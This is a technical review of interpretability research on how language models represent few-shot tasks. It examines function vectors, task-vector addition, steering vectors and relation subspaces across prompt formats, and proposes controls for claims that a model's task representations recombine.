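The experiment is evidence for a relation part ("capital of") that is separate from the step that finds the subject. That step, "last item", isn't itself a subject like France. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work here because selecting a word from the context and transforming a word use different, complementary mechanisms. If so, we shouldn't expect every pair of tasks to combine.

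Function vectors also differ from word offsets like Warsaw − Poland. The same antonym function vector turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", which no constant offset can do. Function vectors have their strongest effect in the early and middle layers and almost none in the late ones, whereas the "capital of" vectors that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT2-Medium work in late layers. Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors trigger non-linear computation in the layers that follow. Tasks can therefore be added together even when, as shown earlier, addition alone can't produce the answers.

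### Two questions about one picture

Subtracting First-Copy cancels "first" and "copy", and also removes the duplicate of whatever all the vectors share. In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) added two task vectors without subtracting anything, in models that read both pictures and text.

In Shi and colleagues' single-attribute tasks, each demonstration shows a picture and a word such as "cube", followed by "yes" or "no". The combined tasks use two attributes, as in "red cube". Following Hendel and colleagues, they extracted each task vector from three demonstrations and a dummy query. They then added the colour vector and the shape vector to the model's state on a prompt with a real query but no demonstrations.

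They compared this sum with a vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task, and with the sum of two randomly chosen subtask vectors. The model IDEFICS-8B answered questions about CLEVR, a set of artificial pictures of simple solids. Across ten pairs of attributes, its average accuracy was 73.5% with demonstrations, 68.5% with the direct vector, 66.5% with the sum and 38.6% with the random sum. The sum and the direct vector differed much more on some pairs. For colour and material, accuracy was 90% with the sum and 72% with the direct vector, but for shape and colour it was 76% with the sum and 97% with the direct vector.

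Sums of three vectors also worked in some cases. For colour, size and material, the sum reached 96%, compared with 86% for the direct vector and 58% for a random sum. For shape, colour and position, the sum reached 52%, compared with 77% for the direct vector and 37% for a random sum.

In two other models, the sums failed on the same kind of picture. These are averages over the five pairs of attributes that all three models share:

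| Model | Three demonstrations | Direct vector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69% | 42% | 20% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56% | 64% | 21% |

For size and position, LLaVA scored 95% with the direct vector and 27% with the sum. On GQA, a set of ordinary photographs, the sums stayed close to the direct vectors in all three models, so the choice of model alone doesn't explain the failure in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. One possible cause is that the shared part m isn't subtracted. Plain addition repeats m, here three times, as it did with the whole hidden states in GPT-J, and some models may be less affected by this than others.

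The failures also show that geometric similarity is weak evidence that a sum will work. On CLEVR, the sums were closest to the direct vectors in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, the two models where they worked worst. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.85 to 0.90 in those models and 0.74 to 0.83 in IDEFICS, depending on the layer.

A single subtask vector would be a harder baseline to beat than a random sum. Suppose half of the questions about red cubes have the answer "yes", and each of the others gets either the colour or the shape wrong, equally often. A model that checks only the colour would answer all of the "yes" questions and half of the others correctly, which is 75% overall. That is higher than the 66.5% that the sums averaged in IDEFICS. Shi and colleagues didn't test single subtask vectors on the combined task. They tested each one only on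 its own subtask, where its accuracy was close to the accuracy with demonstrations. Their random sums show that the choice of vectors matters, but not that the model uses both.

### Mixing relations to complete an analogy

In both experiments, the researchers knew in advance which vectors to add. Kang and colleagues instead worked out the mixture from a single example. They used analogies such as "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?", where the answer is "signal". No one has a ready-made function vector for that relation, but the relation may resemble several known ones.

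They first prepared vectors for 118 known relations. They fine-tuned each function vector by making many small changes to its numbers that raised the probability of the right answers, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. For some relations, ten word pairs were enough. On 15 simple relations, GPT-J's average accuracy without demonstrations rose from 54% with the original vectors to 87% with the fine-tuned ones. They then built a composite vector for each analogy:

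1. Give the model the word "nose" and inject the 118 vectors one at a time, recording how probable each makes "scent".
2. Convert these probabilities into weights that add up to one, using the softmax function.
3. Adjust the weights with a formula w = Ap + b, where p is the list of weights from step 2. Kang and colleagues trained A and b on 2,430 other analogy problems, partly because some of the 118 relations are near-duplicates.
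4. Multiply each vector by its weight, add them all up, and inject the result when the model has to complete the pair that starts with "antenna".

One test used 40 far analogies, whose two pairs come from different domains. The model was scored as right if the correct answer was among its top five answers.

| Model | No vector | Original vectors, adjusted weights | Fine-tuned, unadjusted | Fine-tuned, adjusted |
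|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22.5% | 41.0% | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| GPT-J | 42.5% | 50.5% | 56.5% | 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 | 60.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 57.5% | 56.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% |

In GPT-J, the gain is about seven more problems out of 40. On 374 analogies from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, the full method raised accuracy by 4 to 16 percentage points, though for the two LLaMA models the gain was smaller than the reported standard error. On near analogies such as "furnace is to coal as woodstove is to wood", the LLaMA models' accuracy fell by about three points. Kang and colleagues think that models solve these through associations between words, which the injected vector may weaken.

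It is less clear that the gains come from mixing the right relations. The softmax function replaces each number p with e^p, then divides by the sum of the results. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no relation can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, and none of the 118 relations can get more than about 2.3% of the total. If the program follows the published formula, the unadjusted mixture is therefore close to an unweighted average of all 118 vectors. Yet this mixture accounts for most of the gain on far analogies in all four models. The average might carry little more than an instruction to complete word pairs by relation instead of by association. Injecting the unweighted average would test this.

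The mixture may also amount to picking one relation. The 118 relations include "prevention", with "antidote: poison" as its standard example, and one of the test problems pairs aspirin and pain with muffler and noise. A vector for prevention alone might solve that problem.

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied the method to pictures. They fine-tuned vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of", and mixed them to get four diagonal relations such as "above left". They weighted each vector by the probability it gave to the correct object in an example picture, divided by the total for all four vectors, so the mixing needed no further training. With the mixtures, OpenFlamingo named the correct object 16.8% of the time and Qwen3-VL 45.1%, compared with 8.1% and 28.7% after four demonstrations.

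Each picture contains a reference object and five others, so naming one of the five at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenFlamingo scored below that. Qwen3-VL scored well above it, but "above" alone could explain its result. Two of the four objects placed diagonally around the reference are above it, so a model that chose between them at random would be right half the time. Fu and colleagues compare their mixtures with prompting but not with single directions.

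### Analogies between words

The older kind of vector arithmetic works on words instead of tasks, and its parts are nearer to the hypothesis. In Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, the subject changes from Greece to China while the relation stays the same. On raw hidden states from Llama 2 7B, the calculation works about half the time, and *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* blames the failures on everything else that a hidden state contains. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Let the first two numbers of each vector stand for meaning and the third for spelling:

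| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Greece | (1, 1, 4) |
| Athens | (1, 3, 0) |
| China | (5, 1, 1) |
| Beijing | (5, 3, 9) |

Athens − Greece + China is (5, 3, −3). The first two numbers match Beijing's, but the third is so far off that the nearest word in the table is China. If we ignore the third number, the nearest word is Beijing.

In a real model, nobody knows beforehand which numbers to delete, so the paper uses attention heads as a guide. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word in the text instead of its exact tokens. Every head has a fixed matrix that determines what it takes from a hidden state and writes to the residual stream. The paper adds these matrices for the 80 strongest concept induction heads to get one matrix, L. Multiplying a word's hidden state by L mostly keeps what those heads would copy, which should be the word's meaning.

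For the test, each word follows the same short phrase, such as "She travelled to", so that the model reads it as a place. The researchers record the state at the word's last token, multiply it by L and calculate

L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China)

They then compare the result with the vectors of all the words in that task. The trial succeeds only if L(Beijing) is the nearest. Using L raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. For capitals, that is about as accurate as the model's own answers after five demonstrations. A matrix built from all the heads did worse on most tasks. The researchers could also reduce L to its 256 most important directions, out of 4,096, without losing accuracy, so the meaning that the arithmetic uses fits into a small subspace.

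For spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing, token induction heads do the same job. Plural nouns worked with either kind of head, but plural verbs worked only with token heads, perhaps because a verb's plural has little to do with its meaning. The method failed on opposites, where possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible. When it failed on tasks such as present participles, the nearest word was often one of the words in the sum, as with China in the table.

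This is good evidence that countries and capitals form approximate parallelograms, so that the interaction between country and "capital or country" is small after the projection. But the test only compares vectors with one another and never puts a calculated vector back into Llama 2. The high similarities in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL are a reason not to assume that a nearby vector has the same effect. The choice is also easier than the model's own, because the candidates are the words of one task and not the whole vocabulary. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* speculates on its project page that Athens − Greece in this subspace may be the same vector that Merullo and colleagues found in the later layers of GPT2-Medium. If so, injecting it should turn other countries into their capitals.

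### Sums that steer to an unrelated task

A sum that steers the model might still not work by combining the meanings of its parts. Hewitt showed this with two experiments on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's state to change its behaviour. In the first, he trained a single direction that steers a model to four different tasks, one of which is to write with negative sentiment. Only the length of the added vector determines which task the model does, with one length for each task.

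In the second experiment, mentioned in the first section, two vectors each steer well for their own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. If one vector meant "negative sentiment" and the other had an equally clear meaning, their sum should have produced some blend of the two.

A single non-linear unit shows how both results are possible. Suppose a later layer computes max(0, x + y − 1), and a positive output starts some new behaviour. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) both give zero, so neither starts it. Their sum, (1,1), gives 1, which starts it. Doubling the first vector to (2,0) also gives 1, so the same direction has a different effect at a greater length. A large model has many such units, and training can search for a vector that exceeds some of their thresholds but not others.

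Hewitt trained his vectors to have exactly these effects, adjusting their numbers until the intended text became probable and penalizing other changes to the model's output. His results prove that such vectors exist, but not that they are common. Todd and colleagues computed their three vectors as averages of what GPT-J's attention heads produce on ordinary prompts, without adjusting them to make the sum work. A combination of such averages is very unlikely to trigger "capital of the last item" on 60% of lists for an unrelated reason. The same is true of the sums in IDEFICS.

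In the analogy experiments, Kang and colleagues trained each vector to steer the model and then trained the adjustment of the weights so that mixtures would succeed, though they tested the result on other analogies. Their comparison with untrained function vectors suggests that the training matters a good deal. In LLaMA 3.1, mixtures of the untrained vectors did only 4.5 points better on far analogies than no vector, and slightly worse than no vector when the weights were adjusted. Most of the gain from the fine-tuned mixtures in that model may therefore not come from LLaMA's own representations of the relations.

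Hewitt anticipates this distinction and rejects it. Trained vectors steer the model better than averages and disturb the rest of its output less, and he sees nothing especially natural about the average of many states in a space of thousands of dimensions. He says anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely enough to rule out his counterexamples. That is a fair demand, but the hypothesis is about whether the model produces separate parts when it reads a few-shot prompt, not how well a vector steers it. An average over such prompts is at least made of states the model produced, whereas a trained vector may be unlike any state that occurs in normal use.

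A common way to extract a vector is to subtract the model's state on one prompt from its state on a contrasting prompt, then average the differences over many pairs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that the average steers better when the individual differences point in similar directions, and that steering is unreliable when the behaviour has no coherent direction. A similar check could test recombination by comparing Last-Copy − First-Copy with the same last-minus-first difference for capitals, plurals and antonyms. If these differences point in different directions, there is no single "last instead of first" part to add.

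Another check is to look for the intended concept inside the vector. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to break steering vectors for 950 concepts into features, with four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a vector represents its concept, the matching feature should be among its strongest. It was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoders may be partly responsible, since they also reconstruct task vectors badly. But the result fits Hewitt's warning that a vector can produce a behaviour without being the model's representation of it.

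### Controls for a recombination claim

A convincing claim that a model's task representations recombine would need most of the following controls:

1. **Hold out the combination.** The researchers shouldn't use the combined task to train the vectors, or to choose their weights, strength and layer. Otherwise a successful sum may be a product of the search.
2. **Test each part alone on the combined task.** The sum has to beat the better part, at whatever strength suits that part best. Without this test, "above" can pass for "above left", and colour can pass for colour and shape.
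3. **Test mismatched parts and a plain average.** Random sums of the same length show whether the particular vectors matter. The average of all the vectors shows how much comes from what they share, such as the format of the answers.
4. **Compare with the direct vector and with demonstrations.** These show how well the model can do the combined task at all. A low score for the sum means little if the direct vector scores just as low.
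5. **Vary the strength.** If the parts really add, a somewhat longer or shorter vector should do the same task more or less reliably. A switch to another task, as in Hewitt's first experiment, would count against the claim.
6. **Sort the wrong answers.** For the capital of the last country, "Rome" means that the position part failed, "France" that the transformation failed, and "Italy" that both did. A single accuracy figure hides this.
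7. **Report every combination that was tried.** Todd and colleagues' table would support a much stronger conclusion if it contained only its first four rows.

The hypothesis also requires joining a subject domain to a relation. Sums of first and last items, colours and shapes, or different relations show something about how tasks combine, but none of them does this. The test outlined in the first section would do so directly, with animals and colours as the domains and translation into French and Spanish as the relations. The control with single parts would matter most, because translating an animal is so similar to translating a colour that the vector for translating animals into Spanish might already work on colours. In that case, the relation would transfer, but there would be no separate domain part to add.

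## Does the relation keep the same representation when the prompt changes?

If a language model has a reusable representation of "antonym of", that representation should stay the same when the prompt switches to other examples, another language, a multiple-choice question or a written instruction. Otherwise the model has several narrower representations, such as "antonym of, in multiple choice", and a researcher can recombine each with other concepts only within one kind of prompt.

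The additive formula can take in the format as well. Let g_f be what format f adds whatever the subject and relation. The state is then

h = m + c_s + k_r + g_f + interactions

The hypothesis requires only that k_r stay the same across formats, so that relation and format hardly interact, and g_f can be any size. This matters for interpreting the experiments, because many similarity measures mix k_r with g_f.

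### A small subspace near the end of the model

The result most favourable to a stable relation part comes from Tang and colleagues, whose small subspace in Llama-3-8B recovered most of the accuracy lost to corrupted demonstrations. They used 34 relations from CounterFact, with 12 demonstrations per prompt and 90 held-out queries per relation. To choose a layer, they copied the whole state at the last token from clean runs into corrupted ones. This did almost nothing up to layer 14, had a visible effect from layers 15 to 20 and worked much better after layer 21. They settled on layer 30 of 32 and estimated the subspace there:

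1. Collect the last-token states from clean prompts as the rows of a matrix H.
2. For each prompt, take the vector that the model uses to score the first token of the right answer. These vectors are the rows of a matrix Y.
3. Calculate C = HᵀY/n, where n is the number of prompts. It records how each number in the state varies along with each number in the answer's vector.
4. Break C into pairs of directions, one for states and one for answer vectors, and rank the pairs by how strongly they vary together. (This is a singular value decomposition.)
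5. Keep the top state directions that account for 98% of the total, measured by squared strength.

In the main patching test this left 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. The number stayed between 61 and 74 when Tang and colleagues varied the number of prompts or demonstrations. They repeated the test in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 27, where the same rule gave 45 of 3,584 dimensions. These are the accuracies:

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
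|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| Patch the subspace | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Patch everything outside it | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| Patch the whole state | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| Clean demonstrations | 66.0% | 57.0% |

In Llama, the subspace recovered 20.5 of the 26 points, which is the 78.8% mentioned earlier. The paper inconsistently calls the 40.0% starting point both a corrupted baseline and a zero-shot one. Shuffled examples can push the model toward wrong answers, which leaving the examples out would not do.

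The part of the state outside the subspace contributes more to accuracy than the third row suggests. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues measured how demonstrations change the state and split that change into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it. They then added one part at a time to a run without demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 12, accuracy rose from 39% to 58% with the outside part, from 51% to about 66% with the inside part, and from 55% to 75% with the full prompt.

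They also swapped relations, using subjects that have an answer under both. They ran the model on one relation and replaced the subspace coordinates with those from a run on the other. The model then gave the other relation's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% without a patch. The rate was 2.3% when they patched a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% when they patched a subspace estimated from an unrelated task. So the effect depends on these particular directions, not on the size of the patch.

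The swap also worked for translation. The prompts showed English words with French or Spanish translations and never named the language. Replacing a 92-dimensional subspace changed the output language about two-thirds of the time, while replacing everything outside that subspace never did.

### The relation, the kind of answer or the answer itself?

Tang and colleagues' procedure seems unlikely to isolate directions for the relation from variation between subjects, although they say it does. The matrix Y has different rows for "Paris" and "Tokyo" even though the relation is the same, so any direction that helps to tell answers apart improves the fit. The subspace also has about twice as many directions as the additive formula allows, which is at most 34 for 34 relations. The extra directions may well separate individual answers.

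(For some experiments, Tang and colleagues instead estimated the subspace from the difference between a task run and a run with the subject alone. They don't say which experiments.)

The swaps don't settle the question because both runs had the same subject, so the patch may have copied a finished answer. A patch from a run about France's official language into one about its capital counts as a success if it produces "French", but the model has probably already computed "French" by layer 30 of the language run. A subspace that held only finished answers would therefore pass this test. It would also pass the controls, since neither a random subspace nor one fitted to unrelated answers would contain "French".

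Swapping the whole state redirected 76.0% of answers in one direction and 64.0% in the other, close to the model's ordinary accuracy of 75.0% and 64.0% on the two target relations. I would expect this if the patch simply transfers whatever answer the other run had reached.

A more informative patch would change the subject as well, as in the double test with France and Japan. To separate the relation from the kind of answer, both relations would also need to have answers of the same kind, such as a person's city of birth and city of death. A part that meant only "name a city" would be the same for both relations.

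One of the robustness checks also fits the answer reading better than the relation reading. Tang and colleagues replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random tokens and compared the resulting state with the clean one. The cosine similarity was 0.77 inside the subspace, 0.63 for the whole state and 0.47 outside the subspace. Random answers remove the relation from the prompt, so a part of the state that represents the relation should change a good deal, and more than a part that depends largely on the query. Tang and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the subspace filters out noise.

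The middle layers may be a better place to look for a representation of the relation that stays the same across prompts. When Tang and colleagues estimated a separate subspace at each layer, replacing the whole state began to redirect answers at an earlier layer than replacing only its component in the subspace. So some of the information that determines the answer is present before it aligns with the answer vectors.

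### Rewriting the prompt without changing the answer

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of format with five relations, each written with symbols, in full sentences and as questions and answers. For every prompt they subtracted the state without demonstrations from the state with them. They then calculated silhouette scores, which are near 1 when each item is much closer to its own group than to any other, and near 0 when the groups overlap:

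| Part of the state | Grouped by relation | Grouped by format |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| Subspace | 0.411 | −0.007 |
| Everything outside it | 0.022 | 0.173 |

Inside the subspace, the states form fairly clear groups by relation and no longer group by format. When the same examples appeared in all three formats, the cosine similarity between formats was 0.98 in the subspace and 0.89 for the whole state.

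These formats change how the prompt looks but not the next word. If the query is Japan and the relation is "capital of", the correct next word is "Tokyo" in all three. A subspace fitted to the next word should therefore be unaffected by the format, whether or not it contains a relation.

### Multiple choice

Opiełka and colleagues used a format that does change the next word. Their multiple-choice prompts listed four options for each query, labelled (a) to (d), and the model had to give the letter. The other two formats were open-ended, one in English and one in French or Spanish. They tested seven relations, including antonym, synonym and past tense, with 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 prompts in total.

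They ranked the attention heads of four models by causal effect and by consistency across formats, as described earlier. Their function vectors sum the outputs of the top causal heads. The consistency ranking comes from representational similarity analysis:

1. For each head, calculate the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all.
2. Mark each pair with 1 if both prompts show the same relation and 0 if they don't, ignoring the format.
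3. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

This procedure does not test whether a head affects the answer. Opiełka and colleagues call the summed output of the top heads a "concept vector", though by "concept" they mean the relation.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped by format. Vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. The concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, partly because the ranking selects heads whose outputs group that way.

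Opiełka and colleagues found that the split is not only a result of multiple choice relying on different causal heads. Three heads were among the top ten in all three formats, and their outputs for one relation were also nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Nor does the split only reflect the difference between writing a letter and writing a word, since it remained when the model had to write out the chosen word.

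They conclude that these heads represent something like "antonym in multiple choice". Cosine similarity can't establish that by itself, because a large format part can hide a relation part that never changes. In this made-up example, the first two numbers depend on the format and the third on the relation:

| | antonym | synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | (10,0,1) | (10,0,−1) |
| Multiple choice | (0,10,1) | (0,10,−1) |

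The cosine similarity is 0.01 between the two antonym vectors and 0.98 between the two open-ended vectors. Yet going from synonym to antonym adds (0,0,2) in both formats, as the additive formula requires.

The real figures are consistent with this. If vectors from one format have a similarity of 0.90 whatever their relation, the relation can account for only about a tenth of their squared length. If the parts specific to each format are perpendicular, vectors from different formats would then have a similarity of only about 0.1, even if their relation parts were identical. Subtracting the synonym vector from the antonym vector within each format and comparing the differences would be more informative. The data already exist, and both relations take and return ordinary words, so the domain and the kind of answer would stay nearly constant.

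### Steering from one format to another

The steering experiments show what the vectors do to an answer. Opiełka and colleagues wrote open-ended prompts that mix three demonstrations of one relation, such as antonym, with two translations from English to French. The models usually continue with French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of a French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. They then added ten times an antonym vector to the state at the last token. The largest increases, in percentage points, were:

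| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | starts of French antonyms, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The bracket is the first token of an answer such as "(d)". Other relations and models showed a similar pattern, with exceptions. Function vectors generally steered better when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

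The language results are the best evidence here that part of the representation encodes the relation regardless of the prompt's surface form. Opiełka and colleagues put concept vectors from English antonyms into prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English. For "vivo" (alive), the intended answer was "muerto" (dead), and the vectors pushed towards Spanish antonyms rather than English ones. So the models took the antonym relation from the vector and the language from the prompt. Function vectors did carry a language signal, but it was vague, since those from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French words almost as much as those from French prompts did.

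Concept vectors have almost no effect in a prompt without demonstrations, and seem only to strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows. So the heads that represent the relation most consistently across prompts are not the ones that can make the model do the task without demonstrations. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the consistent heads may detect the relation while the causal heads carry it out, or that they may be a backup that the model doesn't normally need. They didn't test how the two sets of heads interact.

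Another of their experiments suggests that the causal heads do carry some of the same information across formats. They copied a single head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points on average, so its output must contain information about the relation that the model can use in an open-ended prompt. In the opposite direction, the best head added only 2 points, perhaps because the model must also find the letter that matches the answer.

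Multiple-choice vectors produce a bracket when used for steering but the right answer when patched in. This may be because steering adds the format part of the vector at ten times its normal strength, while patching replaces one head's output at normal strength. Subtracting the average multiple-choice vector before steering would test this.

In the theory of Bu and colleagues, a model retrieves one direction a_k for each task. Opiełka and colleagues argue that this direction should also depend on the format. A simpler amendment would keep a_k fixed and add a separate format vector, which is compatible with the similarities they report.

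### Instructions instead of demonstrations

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" conveys the relation without examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the function vector method to such prompts in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They had a larger model write many instructions for each of about 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best. Their uninformative prompts contained random tokens, ordinary text or an instruction for another task instead of shuffled demonstrations. They then patched one head at a time, as before, and summed the average outputs of the top 20 heads.

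In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither instructions nor demonstrations from below 20% to above 50%. But most of the top 20 heads for instructions were different from those for demonstrations. The two sets shared 7 heads in the two Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and 4 in the two with 8 billion.

That overlap is small but well above chance. The 3-billion-parameter models have 672 heads and the 8-billion-parameter models have 1,024, so two random lists of 20 heads would share less than one on average.

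A different list of heads also doesn't imply a different representation, because heads carry information to the last token and two heads can write the same vector there. Davidson and colleagues compared the output directions of the shared heads and found that instructions and demonstrations produced more similar directions in later layers than in earlier ones.

They also built mixed vectors, using the heads from one kind of prompt and the activations from the other. Instruction heads with activations from demonstrations mostly worked better than demonstration heads with activations from instructions. So the heads that matter for instructions also play a small part in processing demonstrations, while the main heads for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

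If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should help more than adding either one, and it usually did. But some models improved about as much when Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, so part of the gain came from the strength of the intervention. They caution that their method can't prove that no common representation exists. They also didn't test task vectors made from whole hidden states, which would include the outputs of both sets of heads.

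Instruction vectors from fine-tuned models also raised accuracy in several of the corresponding base models, sometimes almost to the fine-tuned models' level. These base models can evidently use a representation that they don't readily produce from an instruction.

### New examples and a rotation

The mildest change to a prompt replaces only the examples and keeps the task and format. Tang and colleagues tested this with 50 sets of demonstrations for each of eight relations, after subtracting the state that each query produces without demonstrations. With one example, the coordinates in their subspace depended heavily on which example was used. The coordinates became more uniform as examples were added, with most of the change between one and four examples.

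Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied the same kind of change with a reverse dictionary task. The model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and must give the word. Llama 3.1 70B got 75% right after one example and 88% after 24.

From about the middle of that model, the states for different queries keep much the same arrangement from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues looked for the directions in each layer along which the layers agree, and kept those where the agreement exceeded chance. This gave a subspace of about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, compared with 73 in Llama-3-8B. The larger number is unsurprising because the subspace has to separate well over a thousand different words.

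They corrupted the demonstrations or the query and patched in this subspace from a clean run. At the best layers, patching recovered about 91% of the lost log-probability when the descriptions in the demonstrations were wrong, 88% when the words were wrong, and 98% when the query was wrong. Information from the demonstrations and the query therefore passes through the same subspace. The subspace may still have separate directions for the two, but they didn't test for this.

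The transfer experiment asks whether a difference between two queries in one context, meaning one set of demonstrations, has the same effect in another:

1. In the first context, subtract the state for one query, say the description of a knife, from the state for another, say a spoon.
2. Express the difference in the coordinates of the first context's subspace.
3. Apply an orthogonal transformation, which is a rotation or reflection and so preserves all lengths and angles. Xu and colleagues learned it from other queries.
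4. Add the result to the state for the knife in the second context.

The score is how much this shifts the log-probability of "spoon" relative to "knife". At the best layer the average shift was 17.1, which multiplies the odds by about 27 million if the logarithms are natural. The same patch within one context had a similar effect, and patching a random subspace had a far smaller one. The score doesn't measure how often the new word ranked first.

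Here is a two-number version in which the second context turns everything by 90 degrees:

| | knife | spoon | spoon − knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | (1,1) | (3,1) | (2,0) |
| Second context | (−1,1) | (−1,3) | (0,2) |

In the second context, adding the original difference (2,0) to the knife gives (1,1), which is not the spoon's position. Rotating the difference a quarter turn first gives (0,2), and adding that to the knife gives the spoon's position, (−1,3). So no single vector represents "spoon instead of knife" in both contexts. But the two words are equally far apart in each, and the same quarter turn works for every other pair of words, so the contexts share a structure even though the directions differ.

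If the context rotates the difference between two subjects, that would be a problem for the additive formula, in which the difference is c_s2 − c_s1 in every context. Subject and context would then interact. But the same transformation would apply to every subject, as with the relation-specific matrices of Hernandez and colleagues, so an experimenter who has learned it could still recombine subjects and contexts.

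Llama may not rotate anything. Xu and colleagues fitted the subspace separately in each context, and two fits can describe identical vectors with different axes. Some or all of the transformation may only convert between the two sets of axes. Adding the original difference without transforming it would show how much of the transformation the model itself requires.

The difference they moved was also between subjects, or between their answers, while the relation stayed "name the thing described". They found comparable effects for antonyms and capitals, again within each task. These results support the idea that the arrangement of subjects stays stable when the examples change, which the hypothesis needs, but they don't test k_r.

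### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment changed and what it compared:

| Change to the prompt | What the experiment compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, sentences or questions (Tang and colleagues) | A subspace at layer 30 of 32 | Nearly identical |
| Open-ended or multiple choice (Opiełka and colleagues) | Summed outputs of causal heads | Nearly perpendicular |
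| Open-ended or multiple choice (Opiełka and colleagues) | Summed outputs of consistent heads | Grouped mainly by relation |
| Demonstrations or instructions (Davidson and colleagues) | Lists of the top 20 heads | 4 or 7 in common |
| New examples (Xu and colleagues) | Differences between queries, middle to late layers | Transfer after a rotation or reflection |

A model with one fixed relation part could produce every row. Its causal heads would write a large format part along with the relation, and its consistent heads would write a smaller format part. Different heads would supply the relation depending on whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Near the output, prompts that require the same word would have similar representations whether or not the relation part was fixed. A model with a separate antonym code for each format could also produce most of these results, but it would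 be harder to explain why a head's output from multiple-choice prompts helps in open-ended ones.

A recombination test across formats could distinguish the two possibilities. Subtracting the synonym vector from the antonym vector, both taken from multiple-choice prompts, should cancel the part that encodes the brackets and letters. The difference is then added to an open-ended prompt that demonstrates synonyms. If the relation part is fixed, "hot" should now lead to "cold", but if each format has a separate code, the addition should have little effect or an unrelated one.

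## How do other accounts explain in-context learning?

The concept-plus-relation hypothesis describes how a model represents a few-shot task. Other accounts of in-context learning mostly describe what the model infers from the demonstrations or how it computes the answer from them. Some fit the hypothesis well, and others contradict it.

The accounts differ most clearly when a prompt pairs a familiar subject domain with a familiar relation for the first time. Suppose a model's training text contained lists that translate animals into French, animals into Spanish and colours into French, but no list that translates colours into Spanish. The model has learned from other Spanish text that "verde" means green. Its prompt is "red: rojo, blue: azul, green:". Large models have probably been trained on many lists of colours in Spanish, but the example is simple enough to show what each account implies.

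### Selecting a task known from training

According to the task selection account, a model learns a large set of tasks in training, and the demonstrations only tell it which one to do. This is a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with a belief about how common each task is and updates it with every demonstration. In the version that Han and colleagues adopt, the probability of an answer is a sum over possible tasks z:

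P(answer | query, demonstrations) = Σ_z P(answer | query, z) × P(z | demonstrations)

The last factor is the probability the model assigns to z being the task, given the demonstrations. The factor before it is the probability of the answer if z is the task.

If demonstrations only identify the task, their answers shouldn't have to be right. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that shuffling the answers hardly affected performance. Shuffling hurt performance much more in Todd and colleagues' experiments. The kind of task may explain the difference. Reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" reveal the task even if half the labels are wrong, whereas shuffling antonym pairs leaves unrelated words that don't reveal it.

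What this account predicts for colours into Spanish depends on what the model has beliefs about. If it has one belief per whole task, the untried pairing starts at zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. If it has separate beliefs about domain and relation, the pairing starts above zero. In the training lists, two of three are about animals and two of three are in French, which gives these starting beliefs:

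| Task | Whole tasks | Separate domain and relation |
|---|---|---|
| Animals into French | 1/3 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 |
| Animals into Spanish | 1/3 | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 |
| Colours into French | 1/3 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 |
| Colours into Spanish | 0 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 |

Suppose the right task is translating colours into Spanish, and its initial probability is 1/9. If each demonstration is ten times as probable under this task as under any other, the task's probability rises to 56% after one demonstration and 93% after two. This kind of Bayesian inference is compatible with the hypothesis that models represent a task as a concept plus a relation, but doesn't imply it.

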